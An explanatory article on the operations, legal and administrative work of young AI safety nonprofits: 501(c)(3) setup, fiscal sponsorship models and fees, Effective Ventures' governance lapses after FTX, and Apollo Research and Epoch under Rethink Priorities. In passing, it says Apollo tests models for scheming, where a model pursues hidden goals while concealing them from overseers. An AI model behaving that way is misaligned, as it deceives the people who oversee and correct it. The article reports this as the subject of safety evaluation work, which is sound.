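# Neglected operations, legal and administrative work in young AI safety organizations

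## What a new research organization must have in place

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it happens in small nonprofits, many of them only a few years old, whose founders are usually researchers. Such a nonprofit has to run a payroll, file taxes, sign contracts, get visas for foreign staff, keep accounts and answer to a board. This work, which people in the field call operations, lets an organization employ people, hold money and obey the law. Founders often neglect it until something goes wrong, and then have to decide in a hurry who will do it.

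In the spring of 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which run training programs for the AI safety field, distinguished between hard and soft operations. Hard operations, such as accounting, payroll, tax, law and human resources, require professional expertise. Soft operations include program management, recruiting, events and general coordination, where knowing the field matters more than any qualification. The two organizations think an experienced accountant with no background in AI safety will usually do fine, but a program manager without that background will miss opportunities that an insider would spot.

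Almost everything a founder needs before the first payday is hard operations work, such as payroll and taxes, which she can buy from outside providers. According to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a guide from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, even a chief operating officer almost always leaves payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants, though in a small team the officer may lead hiring or run events.

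### Before the first payday

A hypothetical founder in the United States has a private foundation's offer of $600,000 for the first year and three researchers who have agreed to join, but nothing else in place. She will probably want 501(c)(3) status, the US tax status for charities, which exempts an organization from federal income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. The times below come from Good Structures' *How to start a 501(c)3 nonprofit as quickly as possible*, whose author has started several charities and watched several dozen more ask for a fast decision on their status.

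1. A legal entity. Charities usually incorporate under state law. Delaware takes about two days, or under 24 hours for a few hundred dollars extra. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, will later look for two clauses in the founding document: one that limits the corporation to charitable purposes, and one that passes its assets to other charities if it dissolves. A founder who lives in another state will probably have to register there as well.
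2. An address and a tax number. With a US social security number, the founder gets the tax number online in five minutes. Without one she applies by mail or fax, which adds two weeks. The address has an odd side effect: health insurers price by state, and a New York address will probably double the quotes that a Pennsylvania one would bring.
3. A board, with bylaws and a policy on conflicts of interest. Delaware accepts a single director, but the IRS wants three when the organization applies for charitable status.
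4. The application for that status, Form 1023, where the funder requires it. It costs $600 and takes about 20 minutes, apart from a description of the planned work. It also asks for a three-year budget. The description deserves some care, since the status depends on the organization doing what it described.
5. A bank account. A fast online bank approves an American founder in about a day and a foreign one in about three.
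6. Payroll registration, about two weeks. Good Structures recommends a professional employer organization, a company that runs payroll and benefits for many small employers and spares them most of the state registrations. Health insurance needs around 30 days and a retirement plan 45, so a founder who has promised either to her recruits has to start early.
7. Contracts. She needs a grant agreement with the foundation and written terms for each researcher, covering pay, ownership of the work and whether the person is an employee or an independent contractor.
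8. Insurance, about a month. Many organizations buy general liability cover and a policy against claims on directors and officers. An employer also needs workers' compensation insurance, which a professional employer organization normally includes.
9. Accounts. Setting them up takes a day, and a spreadsheet will do for the first month.

Many of these steps can be done at the same time. Charitable status takes the longest, but the founder can run a payroll without it. If the organization applies within 27 months of incorporation, its status will count from the day it incorporated once the IRS approves the application. Until then, she may not have any money to pay people. A public charity can usually give to a corporation that is still waiting for approval. A private foundation, like the one in this example, would have to take on "expenditure responsibility", a legal duty to monitor how the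 recipient spends the grant. Many donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants, are unwilling to do that.

The IRS reported in early 2026 that it decided 80% of applications for tax-exempt status on Form 1023 within 191 days, and that it had not yet assigned applications received after September 8, 2025. It decides 80% of applications on the shorter Form 1023-EZ within 22 days, but only organizations that expect to receive about $50,000 a year or less may use that form, which rules out nearly any organization with three salaries to pay.

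She can ask the IRS to take her case early. According to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*, one accepted reason is a pending grant whose loss would damage the organization's ability to keep operating. If all goes well, approval takes about 30 days, and the whole sequence from idea to staff on payroll takes about 40. Good Structures puts the chance of meeting the requested date at roughly 60%. The remaining applicants still get approved faster than they would in the ordinary queue, but some wait a few months. The recommended method is to fax the request, because the sound of the machine prompts someone to pull the file. Every successful request reported in Good Structures involved a donor who was giving between 10% and 50% of the first-year budget, whereas her donor is giving all of it. Her request might still work, but she would be unwise to promise three people a start date that depends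 on it.

### Borrowing a charity's status

The usual way around the wait for charitable status is a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and holds a project's money, normally for a percentage. The two common forms of fiscal sponsorship differ in almost all their legal consequences.

In comprehensive sponsorship, often called Model A, the founder does not set up an organization. Her project becomes a program of the sponsor, which receives the foundation's grant. The sponsor books the $600,000 as a restricted fund, meaning money that it may lawfully spend only on her project, and takes its percentage. This is strictly an internal charge rather than a fee, because the project's assets belong to the sponsor, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains. The founder and her three researchers become the sponsor's employees. The sponsor owns whatever they write or code unless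 a written agreement says otherwise, as Superbloom (2026), a sponsor of public-interest technology projects, states in its terms. Someone with a claim against the project sues the sponsor.

A fiscal sponsor's board has final authority over the project. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives the example of a community garden: if the sponsor dislikes the garden's direction, the sponsor's board can change that direction as it sees fit. The project's money also legally belongs to the sponsor, so it can be at risk if the sponsor gets into financial trouble, and sponsors do sometimes fail.

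Grant-based sponsorship, or Model C, keeps the sponsor and the project separate. The foundation pays the sponsor, which approves the project as a recipient and passes the money on under a grant agreement. The researchers work for the founder's own organization, which can keep the rights to what they produce and carries nearly all of the legal liability. The sponsor remains answerable to the IRS for the charitable use of the money, so it asks for regular reports, and it may choose to reimburse expenses instead of paying up front. Reimbursement would be awkward for a new group with three salaries due and no reserves. This arrangement takes care of only one of the nine items above. The founder can raise money under the sponsor's charitable status, but she still needs a payroll, contracts, insurance and accounts of her own.

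Sponsors usually charge 10–15% for comprehensive sponsorship and 4–9% for grant-based sponsorship, according to Northeastern University School of Law. Superbloom charges 10% on the first $500,000 a year and 7% above that, but 15% on the first $500,000 of government grants.

Sponsors that specialize in AI safety or work in related areas tend to charge less than the general range. Ashgro's *FAQs* list a fee of 5–10% of total project revenue, depending on the project's size, headcount and complexity. Ashgro takes only AI safety projects, generally under comprehensive sponsorship, and the project lead becomes an Ashgro employee. It considers an independent researcher with a grant, or the leader of a new five-person policy group, a good fit. It handles accounting, legal and tax compliance, and gives project leads a portal that shows their remaining funds. As part of a 501(c)(3), a project may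 not support candidates for office and can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation, so a policy group should check these limits before it considers fees.

Convergence Analysis is a research nonprofit that also hosts a few outside teams alongside its own research. According to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, it charges about 7% of what a program spends, which is easier on programs that start slowly than a percentage of what they raise. It wants programs that will spend at least $100,000 a year and start within six months, and it promises a decision within two weeks of an introductory call. For the programs it accepts, it holds the grants, pays the team, keeps the books and files the returns. The project team still does its own fundraising, recruiting and management.

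SparkWell, a program of the charity Anti Entropy, sponsors projects for 6, 12 or 24 months, after which they should be independent organizations. It charges 7% of funds raised, with a minimum of $10,000 over the life of the project, so projects that raise less than about $143,000 pay a higher rate. The fee includes insurance, bookkeeping, help with forming a board and up to six months of support after departure. SparkWell hires employees through Deel, an employer of record, which is a company that legally employs workers for organizations with no legal entity in the workers' country. Applicants need confirmed or likely funding. One project lead says on SparkWell's site that the program had his project running "in a matter of weeks". SparkWell chose this testimonial, so it is weak evidence, but the time is credible because a sponsor already has the legal entity and tax status that a new charity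 has to wait for.

The *Founder Toolkit* from AISafety.com, a directory for the AI safety field, lists at least seven fiscal sponsors as of its March 2026 update. They include Players Philanthropy Fund, a generalist sponsor with over 600 projects, and Rethink Priorities, whose sponsorship program two well-known AI research groups used.

### Agencies and universities

An operations agency does administrative work for a fee but does not house the client within its own legal entity. Impact Ops, which three co-founders started in April 2023, had grown to 11 specialists and more than 50 active clients two years later. It works in six areas: finance, recruitment, entity setup, due diligence on donors and others, audits of clients' operations, and internal systems. By its own count, it had helped more than 15 projects register entities or set up the infrastructure around them, and had supported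 over 80 hiring rounds. Clients do not need charitable status, and many have nothing to do with AI. Their fees fund the agency and came to over $1 million in the first two years. That averages roughly $20,000 per client, though the amounts probably vary widely because one client may want a background check and another may want its books kept.

Two founders of an AI safety nonprofit, asking for advice in *Fiscal sponsorship, ops support, or incubation?*, had gathered that using an agency was the fastest option and gave them the most freedom. An agency could register an entity within a couple of weeks, and they would not be tied to a parent organization's policies or reputation. This is right for a founder whose donor is flexible about legal status. If the funder requires a 501(c)(3), a newly registered organization still has to wait for the IRS to process its application, so a fiscal sponsor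 will be faster. The founders had also heard that incubators, which take founders through a program in cohorts, are the most likely to provide such help for free.

The remaining route is to work inside a university, which already has a payroll, lawyers, insurance and charitable status. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, did this for 19 years. It was older and larger than the organizations discussed here, with around 40 staff at its peak. The best account of it is Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, written by an insider who warns that it is not unbiased. Sandberg recounts that one small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. It was also nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. The Faculty of Philosophy froze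 the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

Sandberg partly blames FHI for investing too little in its relations with the faculty. Better diplomacy might have saved it. A new group that depends on a host faces the same risk, because a team that is not its own legal entity cannot hire anyone or accept a grant once its host refuses. A comprehensive sponsor formally has the same power but, unlike a philosophy faculty, it earns its income from the projects it sponsors.

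Research groups already inside a university can get some help. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, has worked with such groups since 2017, buying them equipment and software and hiring experts to support their research. It has provided over $6 million of this support, at universities including Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford and MIT.

For the founder with $600,000 from a private foundation, the routes compare roughly as follows.

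| Route | Time until she can pay staff from the grant | First-year cost | Who has the last word | Who answers a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own charity | About 40 days at best; more than six months if the IRS does not hurry | $600 for Form 1023, plus registration, insurance, payroll service and any lawyer | Her board | Her organization |
| Comprehensive sponsor | Weeks, once the sponsor accepts her | $30,000–60,000 at Ashgro; $42,000 at SparkWell | The sponsor's board | The sponsor |
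| Grant-based sponsor | Weeks, but she must also build her own entity and payroll | $24,000–54,000 at the usual 4–9%, plus her own administration | Her board, subject to the grant terms | Mostly her organization |
| Own charity with an agency's help | A couple of weeks to register, then the same IRS wait | The agency's fees on top of the costs of her own charity | Her board | Her organization |
| University | Depends on the faculty's approval of each post and grant | Often a share of the grant as overhead | The university | The university |

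The first row looks like a bargain mainly because it leaves out the founder's own hours, her scarcest resource. The routes can also be combined. SparkWell passes its financial work to Impact Ops, and a founder can spend her first year under a sponsor while her own application is pending. In that case, she should have the exit terms written into the sponsorship agreement before she signs. Northeastern University School of Law advises agreeing at the outset, while the sponsor still wants her business, on a timeline, the transfer of assets and what happens to continuing work.

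### Why founders put it off

None of this is hard compared with the research. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one* attributes the delay to researchers starting and leading these organizations. Running an organization takes other skills, so they struggle with administration at the expense of research that nobody else can do. A board and written policies feel premature to a handful of colleagues until a funder, a new hire or a quarrel forces them to address the matter. The writer, an operations specialist with twelve years in other sectors, reports no experience of AI safety organizations, so this is an argument by analogy. It is plausible, and FHI offers some support.

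Good administration is also hard to notice. In Sandberg's report, Bostrom describes administrators at FHI who cleared their inboxes over weekends and, in one case, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. He doubted that even the institute's researchers fully appreciated this work. A founder who has only worked as a researcher is therefore unlikely to know how much administration went on around her in previous jobs.

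Skipping a legal or administrative step rarely causes an immediate problem. For charitable status to count from the date of incorporation, a new organization must apply within 27 months, which is long enough to forget the deadline. The IRS expects an annual return even while the application is pending, so a founder who thinks the paperwork starts with the approval letter can miss a filing before the letter arrives. A missing exit clause in a sponsorship agreement causes no trouble until the founder wants to leave the sponsor. A contractor who should have been an employee can be paid for months before a tax office or the contractor questions the arrangement.

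## Effective Ventures: an umbrella charity that outgrew its administration

Effective Ventures (EV) put off much of this work for about ten years, while it grew from a host for two small projects into a group with a combined budget of over $100 million. It consisted of two linked charities, Effective Ventures Foundation (EV UK) and Effective Ventures Foundation USA (EV US). It began in 2011 as a legal home for 80,000 Hours and for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Until August 2022, EV was called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). That name now belongs to what was one of EV's projects, which runs conferences and supports local groups.

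EV is older and far larger than the organizations a new AI safety founder is likely to run, and AI was only one of its interests, but it housed several younger safety groups. By November 2022 it had about a dozen projects, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research group; BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety and related subjects; and Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. Its other projects included a magazine, a fellowship for teenagers, several grantmaking funds and Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that EV had bought for conferences.

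EV was a comprehensive sponsor, so its projects were legally part of it. A project could start quickly, hire in both countries, offer tax relief to donors in both, and use a shared operations team. That team had begun as two people serving one project. In 2022, under the name EV Ops, it was expanding to take on more organizations.

### Growth without executives

EV UK's income was £18.7 million in the year to June 2021, according to *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, its entry in the Open Charities database. The next year it was almost £56 million, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). The figures below come from that report and the charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), and cover only the UK charity.

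| Year to June | Income | Program staff | Support staff | Support costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £55.7 million | 36 | 13 | £2.1 million |
| 2023 | £62.0 million | 86 | 16 | £7.5 million |
| 2024 | £31.7 million | 93 | 16 | £6.2 million |
| 2025 | £12.1 million | 56 | 12 | £4.4 million |

Between the first two rows, EV UK added 50 program staff and three support staff. The number of program staff per support employee rose from three to more than five. Contractors filled some of the gap and cost about £756,000 in the year to June 2023.

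Neither charity had a chief executive before the crisis of November 2022, and the boards made the decisions an executive would normally make for a dozen projects. EV UK had one in-house lawyer, who started in July 2022 and covered every project that operated in the UK. EV US had no full-time in-house lawyer. Zach Robinson, whom EV US hired as its chief executive in January 2023, thinks the board members spent more time on EV than most charities get from their boards, but that each project still got too little oversight. The boards had started to discuss reforms before November 2022 but had done little about them.

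Robinson knew the organization well, though he has an interest in its reforms looking successful. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, agrees with him on the main points. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that EV UK had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew. The charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, and neither trustees nor staff had received formal training in recognizing or raising them. Two trustees needed that training because they also had roles at the FTX Foundation, a large donor to EV. One was its chief executive, and the other was an unpaid adviser to its grantmaking fund. The Commission found that it was unclear at any given time whether they were acting for EV or for the donor.

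In 2022 some EV projects spent grant money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Of EV's lapses, this is the one a small organization could most easily repeat. EV held all its money in the same legal entities, so these projects were in effect spending unrestricted funds that EV had not assigned to any of them. EV also had no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money. The foundation could have failed to pay even without any wrongdoing, because its wealth came from cryptocurrency, whose prices fell steeply that year. Robinson advises other charities to ask donors to pay in advance.

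According to EV UK's accounts, four project funds were in deficit in June 2023. The largest deficit, £1,403,659, belonged to the Atlas Fellowship, a program for high school students that had left EV during the year. EV UK covered it with unrestricted money, which reduced the reserves that the remaining projects all relied on.

### How one donor's collapse reached every project

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Eight days after the filing, EV UK reported to the Charity Commission that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. The trustees set this money apart and asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects an organization from prosecution when it handles money it suspects may come from crime.

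The managers of a bankrupt company's estate try to recover money for its creditors, and recent gifts are an obvious source. Any claim would be against EV, because it was the legal entity that had taken the money. Even a project that had never received money from FTX was therefore part of the same potential defendant. Donor restrictions offered some protection, since in some jurisdictions restricted funds are safe even from a charity's creditors. But that protection depends on the charity having managed its finances correctly, and the Commission found EV UK's controls weak in this area.

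At first, EV did not know how much FTX money it had. Its staff had to work out which of the two charities held which funds, which of FTX's many companies to count, how much the projects had already spent, and how to treat promised transfers that had never reached the bank.

The two charities settled with the estate in late 2023, paying back the full $26,786,503 they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV UK paid $4,246,503, according to the Charity Commission, and EV US paid the remaining $22.5 million or so. The money was either FTX's own or came from donors who had agreed to that use. Until the settlement, 13 months after the bankruptcy, EV could not assure donors to its projects, such as someone supporting GovAI's research in spring 2023, that their donations would not go toward it.

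In November and December 2022, EV also required staff and board members to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. It loosened the rule in late December and again in February 2023, after which the rule covered only statements about EV's own relationship with FTX and EV's legal structure. The rule was needed because the projects shared a legal entity. Someone at CEA might have had good reason to speak to worried supporters, but if an opposing lawyer could use the remark, every other project would share the consequences, including those with no interest in discussing FTX.

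Having two charities in two countries made this harder. Legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep its lawyers' advice from an opponent, covers less in the UK than in the US, while Americans sue more readily. A memo that circulated between EV UK and EV US might get the weaker British protection and still be exposed to American lawsuits. EV's staff spent a long time learning how this worked, and some believe the first advice they got was wrong. When they pressed their outside lawyers, they often found that the warnings had been broader than necessary, but few people had time to press. Robinson is unsure whether the policy was a mistake overall, but he thinks it damaged trust in EV because the best-informed people said the least.

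The Commission opened its inquiry on December 19, 2022, and closed it 17 months later. In February 2023 EV UK reported a second serious incident to the Commission, unrelated to FTX, about a trustee's conduct before he joined the board. The same few people had to handle a bankruptcy claim, the Commission's inquiry and a misconduct investigation at once, with a legal department that had consisted of one person a few months before.

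EV's projects had never agreed on how much risk the group should take. Some made grants, some sought publicity, and some had no public link to effective altruism. EV had not told projects when they joined how much risk it would accept, so the rules it wrote in 2023 were compromises that annoyed different projects for different reasons. Before signing with a comprehensive sponsor, a founder can ask how much risk the sponsor will accept, what other projects it hosts, which of them could attract a lawsuit or a scandal, and whose money covers a project that overspends.

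### Legal debt

EV hired chief executives for both charities within about two months of the bankruptcy, which cut the number of people who had to agree on an urgent decision from seven to two. It then built a legal team, hired more experienced finance staff and wrote down which powers the UK board had delegated to whom. Projects had to keep enough money in reserve to close in an orderly way. Staff had to check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. New board members had to declare their investments, gifts and close relationships, and the boards asked about conflicts before each vote.

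Most of this was ordinary policy work that EV could have done years earlier. Robinson calls the consequences of waiting "legal debt". An organization that skips a policy or an agreement saves money at first, but it will probably need the document eventually, and writing it in a crisis costs much more. Outside lawyers cost more than in-house ones, and even more at short notice. An organization in a hurry also chooses its lawyers badly. EV found the quality of its outside counsel very uneven and regretted not vetting them more carefully, but replacing a firm halfway through a case means paying another firm to learn the case. Recruiting also gets harder. One candidate told Robinson that they were keen on a career writing this kind of policy, but not while a regulator was watching.

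Until December 2022, EV UK was the sole member of EV US, which in effect gave it control. The charities then separated and wrote an affiliation agreement setting out how independent their boards were, what resources they shared and how they would communicate. This work did not depend on FTX, but they did it during the inquiry, at great expense, because an unclear structure could have confused regulators who were already asking questions.

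The late separation also affected EV UK's accounts. EV UK controlled EV US until December 7, 2022, so its accounts should have included EV US's figures up to that day. It left them out from July 1, and the auditor issued a qualified opinion, accepting the accounts except on that point. The same accounts list an "overrun fee" of £27,000 for the auditor, nearly as much as the fee for a year's ordinary audit. EV UK was 159 days late in filing its annual return for the year to June 2022 with the regulator, according to the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*.

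EV UK's professional fees, which include legal work and probably other services, came to £1.94 million in the year to June 2023, more than the £1.73 million it paid in salaries to its support staff. The fees were £1.74 million the next year and then fell to £0.51 million. Robinson argues that a legal team hired before the crisis would have done much of the work for less. The figures are consistent with that, but they do not show how much of the work was avoidable.

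Better administration clearly could not have prevented all of EV's trouble over FTX. EV commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. The investigation and related work cost over $750,000 in legal fees, not counting staff time. A charity whose major donor turns out to be a criminal will probably need a similar investigation however good its policies are. Better checks on donors would not have helped much either. EV's current screening tool relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misconduct, and Robinson doubts that EV's current checks would have caught FTX. Earlier spending on administration would have made the response cheaper and calmer, but EV would still have had to pay the FTX money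 back.

The crisis was also hard on the people who dealt with it. Even after the chief executives arrived, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. In late December 2022 someone told Robinson that one day of the coming weekend would be their first day off since the bankruptcy. Some at EV argued against hiring because nobody had time to run a hiring round, which Robinson now considers a mistake. He also came to think EV had put too little weight on professional experience compared with commitment to the mission, though others who had gone through the same cases found the evidence mixed.

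A new safety group should copy very little of this at first. Robinson accepts the usual advice that a startup should not obsess over compliance, and he says the need for it depends on an organization's size and public exposure. A five-person group does not need a legal department. But an organization of any size could close two of EV's gaps with almost no effort, by adopting a rule against spending a grant before it arrives and keeping a written list of each board member's ties to donors. The list is particularly relevant in AI safety, where a few funders support much of the field and their staff often sit on boards.

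### The case for EV

The Commission's overall verdict was favorable. It found that the trustees had complied with their legal duties after the collapse, acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's assets, taken independent legal advice and cooperated fully. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. EV had begun its reforms on its own initiative. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Statement from Effective Ventures Foundation* (2024) welcomed this as a finding of no wrongdoing. That is a fair reading, although the inquiry also criticized the charity's financial controls, its handling of conflicts and its lack of clear complaints processes.

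The Commission examined whether trustees had met their duties, which is a lower standard than a project should want from its sponsor. The projects seem to have been fairly satisfied. During the crisis, several project leaders told Robinson that joining EV had been the right choice, and outside organizations kept asking to join. The leaders' comments are weak evidence, because people who depend on a sponsor may be polite to its chief executive, but organizations that asked to join during a public scandal were presumably sincere. The head of Giving What We Can during this period credited EV's team with helping it set up sound governance from its first day as an independent charity.

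The projects also kept working. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) reports that GovAI hosted 39 fellows in 2024, up from 30 the year before. GovAI published about 24 papers and reports in 2024, down from about 53 in 2023, but research output varies for many reasons and no evidence links the drop to EV. By March 2024, all the projects that had lost FTX funding had either changed their plans or found other donors. Throughout, EV kept providing the basic services a research group needed, paying staff and receiving donations.

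### Leaving the umbrella

In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to move every project into its own legal entity and to sponsor no new ones. EV US's board made the same decision, and EV announced the plan in December along with the settlement. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Separation would keep one project's legal or financial trouble from affecting the others, and several small organizations are less attractive to sue than one large one. Each project would also get a board that supervised nothing else. Robinson thinks GovAI and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, gained very little from sharing a legal entity. He still thinks there is a place for sponsors of this kind, but he would rather someone started a new one than repaired EV.

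EV expected the departures to take one to two years. Longview and BlueDot left in February 2024, about three months after the decision, and Giving What We Can left at the end of August. GovAI took a year, leaving on November 15, 2024. Forethought left in February 2025, 80,000 Hours on March 31, and Non-Trivial, the fellowship for teenagers, in April. Projects could take EV's policies with them as templates, so some of what EV had paid for in 2023 was still useful to them.

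To leave Effective Ventures, 80,000 Hours set up two UK entities. 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit, runs the website, podcast, job board and advising, and houses the operations staff. 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. The company has five directors and the charity three trustees, with one person on both boards. The move took a little over 15 months from announcement to completion. The organization expects more control over its systems and staff benefits, and no change to its programs. 80,000 Hours was an established organization with a large staff and an existing umbrella to help it move, so a young research group should not expect to do the same quickly.

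CEA's plan was more complicated, because it decided to leave together with EA Funds, EV's main grantmaking project. The two had run as one project between 2017 and 2020. Their leaders gave strategic reasons for merging, but much of their argument was administrative. They thought EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA than alone, because it is so difficult to run a charity that raises money and makes grants in several countries. CEA had already invested in its own systems and planned a board of five. EV's top lawyer was due to move to CEA, and CEA's chief operating officer had served on the EV US board.

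They set July 1, 2025, as the date for both the exit and the merger, and many of the same people had to work on both. EA Funds stopped processing new grant recommendations for June and July. Applicants who missed the cutoff in early May had to wait until at least August, so the reorganization delayed funding for small projects that needed a grant that summer. When the accounts closed on June 30, the fund that paid for EA Funds' operations had a deficit of £141,442, which CEA agreed to cover.

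The projects are now separate legal entities, but they are not fully independent of one another. The person who sits on both of 80,000 Hours' boards is CEA's chief operating officer, the same former EV board member. EV's top lawyer became a trustee of the 80,000 Hours charity, alongside Longview's chief operating officer. The new organizations no longer share liability, but they draw on the same few people who understand charity administration and know the field. A new safety group looking for an experienced board member will compete for those people too.

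EV itself has taken longer to close than planned. Its UK trustees first expected it to wind down "in 2025 or beyond". In the accounts they signed in January 2026, they changed that to 2026 or beyond and said the departures were still unfinished but expected to be complete in the coming year. The wind-down also included selling Wytham Abbey, which EV UK had bought in April 2022 and put up for sale two years later. EV UK wrote £8.6 million off the building's value and sold it for £6 million in November 2025. While the house was on the market, much of the charity's unrestricted money was tied up in it. In June 2025 EV UK had £62,563 in free reserves, and its support costs for the year were £4.4 million.

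Companies House's filing record for *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)* showed no application to dissolve the company as of May 2026. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* showed that the charity was still registered in July 2026, with three trustees. EV UK still had to maintain a board and file returns more than two and a half years after deciding to close.

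## Apollo Research and Epoch: buying operations from a sponsor

EV's projects left because EV was closing, but Apollo Research and Epoch AI left a sponsor that still takes on new projects. They are therefore a better guide to what a young group gets for a sponsor's fee and how much work it takes to leave. Apollo tests advanced AI models for deception, especially scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding this from the people who oversee it. Epoch collects data on AI progress and studies where it is heading. Both spent their early years as projects of Rethink Priorities, a California charity founded in 2018 that researches animal welfare, global health, AI and other subjects.

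### What the sponsor sold

Rethink Priorities launched its Special Projects program in 2022, after growing from one and a half full-time staff to nearly 50 in four years. In the announcement, it called operations one of its key strengths and offered to handle operations for outside groups. Epoch was among the first to join the program.

Under the program, Rethink Priorities employed a group's staff through its American or British entity, or through an employer of record elsewhere, and handled their pay, benefits and visa applications. It also received the group's grants, kept its books and dealt with its contracts and invoices. It would run a hiring round, find an event venue or train a new manager too, so a group could get both hard and soft operations from the same team. According to Rethink Priorities, each project had its own contact on that team. The team would coordinate and review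 grant applications, but it would not write them or speak to funders for a project.

Rethink Priorities told founders that they would make their own decisions, but this was comprehensive sponsorship, so the charity had the final say. At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities held $1.94 million for Apollo and $1.36 million for Epoch, and sponsored projects accounted for $6.6 million of its $10.4 million in restricted funds, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025).

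Sharing a bank account with a sponsor has side effects that founders may overlook. Rethink Priorities' deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit by about $17.7 million, so a bank failure could have cost the projects money too. The charity also recorded all of that year's bank interest, $638,944, as unrestricted income, so a founder with a large balance may want to ask who keeps the interest.

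The program had five full-time staff in 2023, four for much of 2024 and five at the end of 2025. According to Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, the program sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024, with combined forecast spending of $6.45 million, an average of a little over $900,000 each. The running totals below come from Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* and Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a nonprofit database entry.

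| Total since July 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | 71 | 195 |
| Projects supported | 12 | 15 |
| Hiring rounds completed | 7 | 16 |
| Project staff onboarded | 71 | 114 |
| UK and US visa applications | 20 | 32 (successful ones only) |
| In-person events | 8 | 20 |

Both sets of totals also include 42 staff whom the program recruited itself. That number is probably out of date, because the program completed nine more hiring rounds between the two dates.

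The program is hard to get into. In 2024 and 2025 it received 124 expressions of interest, some perhaps from groups that had applied before, and grew by only three projects. In 2026 it was still accepting expressions of interest, and Rethink Priorities planned to issue another call for proposals and take on new projects, mainly ones that address risks from AI. Fees for new projects typically start at 14%, near the top of the usual range for comprehensive sponsorship and well above Ashgro's 5–10%. The founder with $600,000 would pay about $84,000 if the fee applied to her whole grant. That is reasonable if she wants someone to run her hiring, but poor value if she mainly needs payroll.

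### Growing fast under a sponsor

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with what it called an unusually large team and a $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget. It planned to leave its sponsor after 6 to 12 months but had not decided whether to become a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose.

By its first anniversary, Apollo Research had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. It reported that new employees could usually contribute to its main projects within one or two weeks, and it credited this to having put sound processes in place first (Apollo Research, 2024). Its spending had stayed within 2% of budget for two quarters, and its money came from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. It hired five more people in the second half of 2024. According to Apollo Research's *18-month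 update* (2024), spending was within 3% of budget in each of that year's first three quarters.

These are Apollo's own figures, and it does not say how much of the credit belongs to Rethink Priorities. It also had its own chief operations officer, Chris Akin, who writes in a testimonial on the sponsor's site that the Special Projects team let Apollo launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own". Apollo's frank list of first-year mistakes is better evidence, since it wasn't written to advertise the sponsor. Apollo had taken on projects that were too ambitious, waited too long to share its interpretability research and gone without official advisers for months. The list doesn't mention payroll, tax, contracts or visas. A group that doubles in eight months and does its own administration would usually have a few problems of that kind to report.

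A young group can probably double in size without building its own payroll and human resources if it has a capable sponsor and a senior person to deal with the sponsor. Apollo had both, so it is hard to say whether the sponsor alone would have been enough.

Apollo's leaders still had to raise the money, which took a significant part of their time, far more than they had expected, and came at the expense of research. Because funding was short and uncertain, Apollo could not make job offers quickly or match the salaries strong candidates expected, and some of those candidates went to industry. By December 2024 Apollo had dealt with most of its first-year problems, but it was still looking for funders who would commit a million dollars or more on a recurring basis.

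The sponsor's terms excluded most of this work, and a different sponsor might not have helped much either, because funders considering a large grant to a research group usually want to talk to the people who lead the research. A founder who buys operations should expect to save the time she would have spent on payroll and visas, but still spend as much time raising money.

### Epoch's "hundreds of hours"

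Epoch started in April 2022 and soon had 13 people, equivalent to nine full-time staff. In its first impact report, Epoch called the Special Projects team "a core part of our success". Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told the sponsor, Rethink Priorities, that the team had "freed hundreds of hours of work" and that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without it. Rethink Priorities published his statement as a testimonial in a November 2023 call for new projects and has used it in later advertisements.

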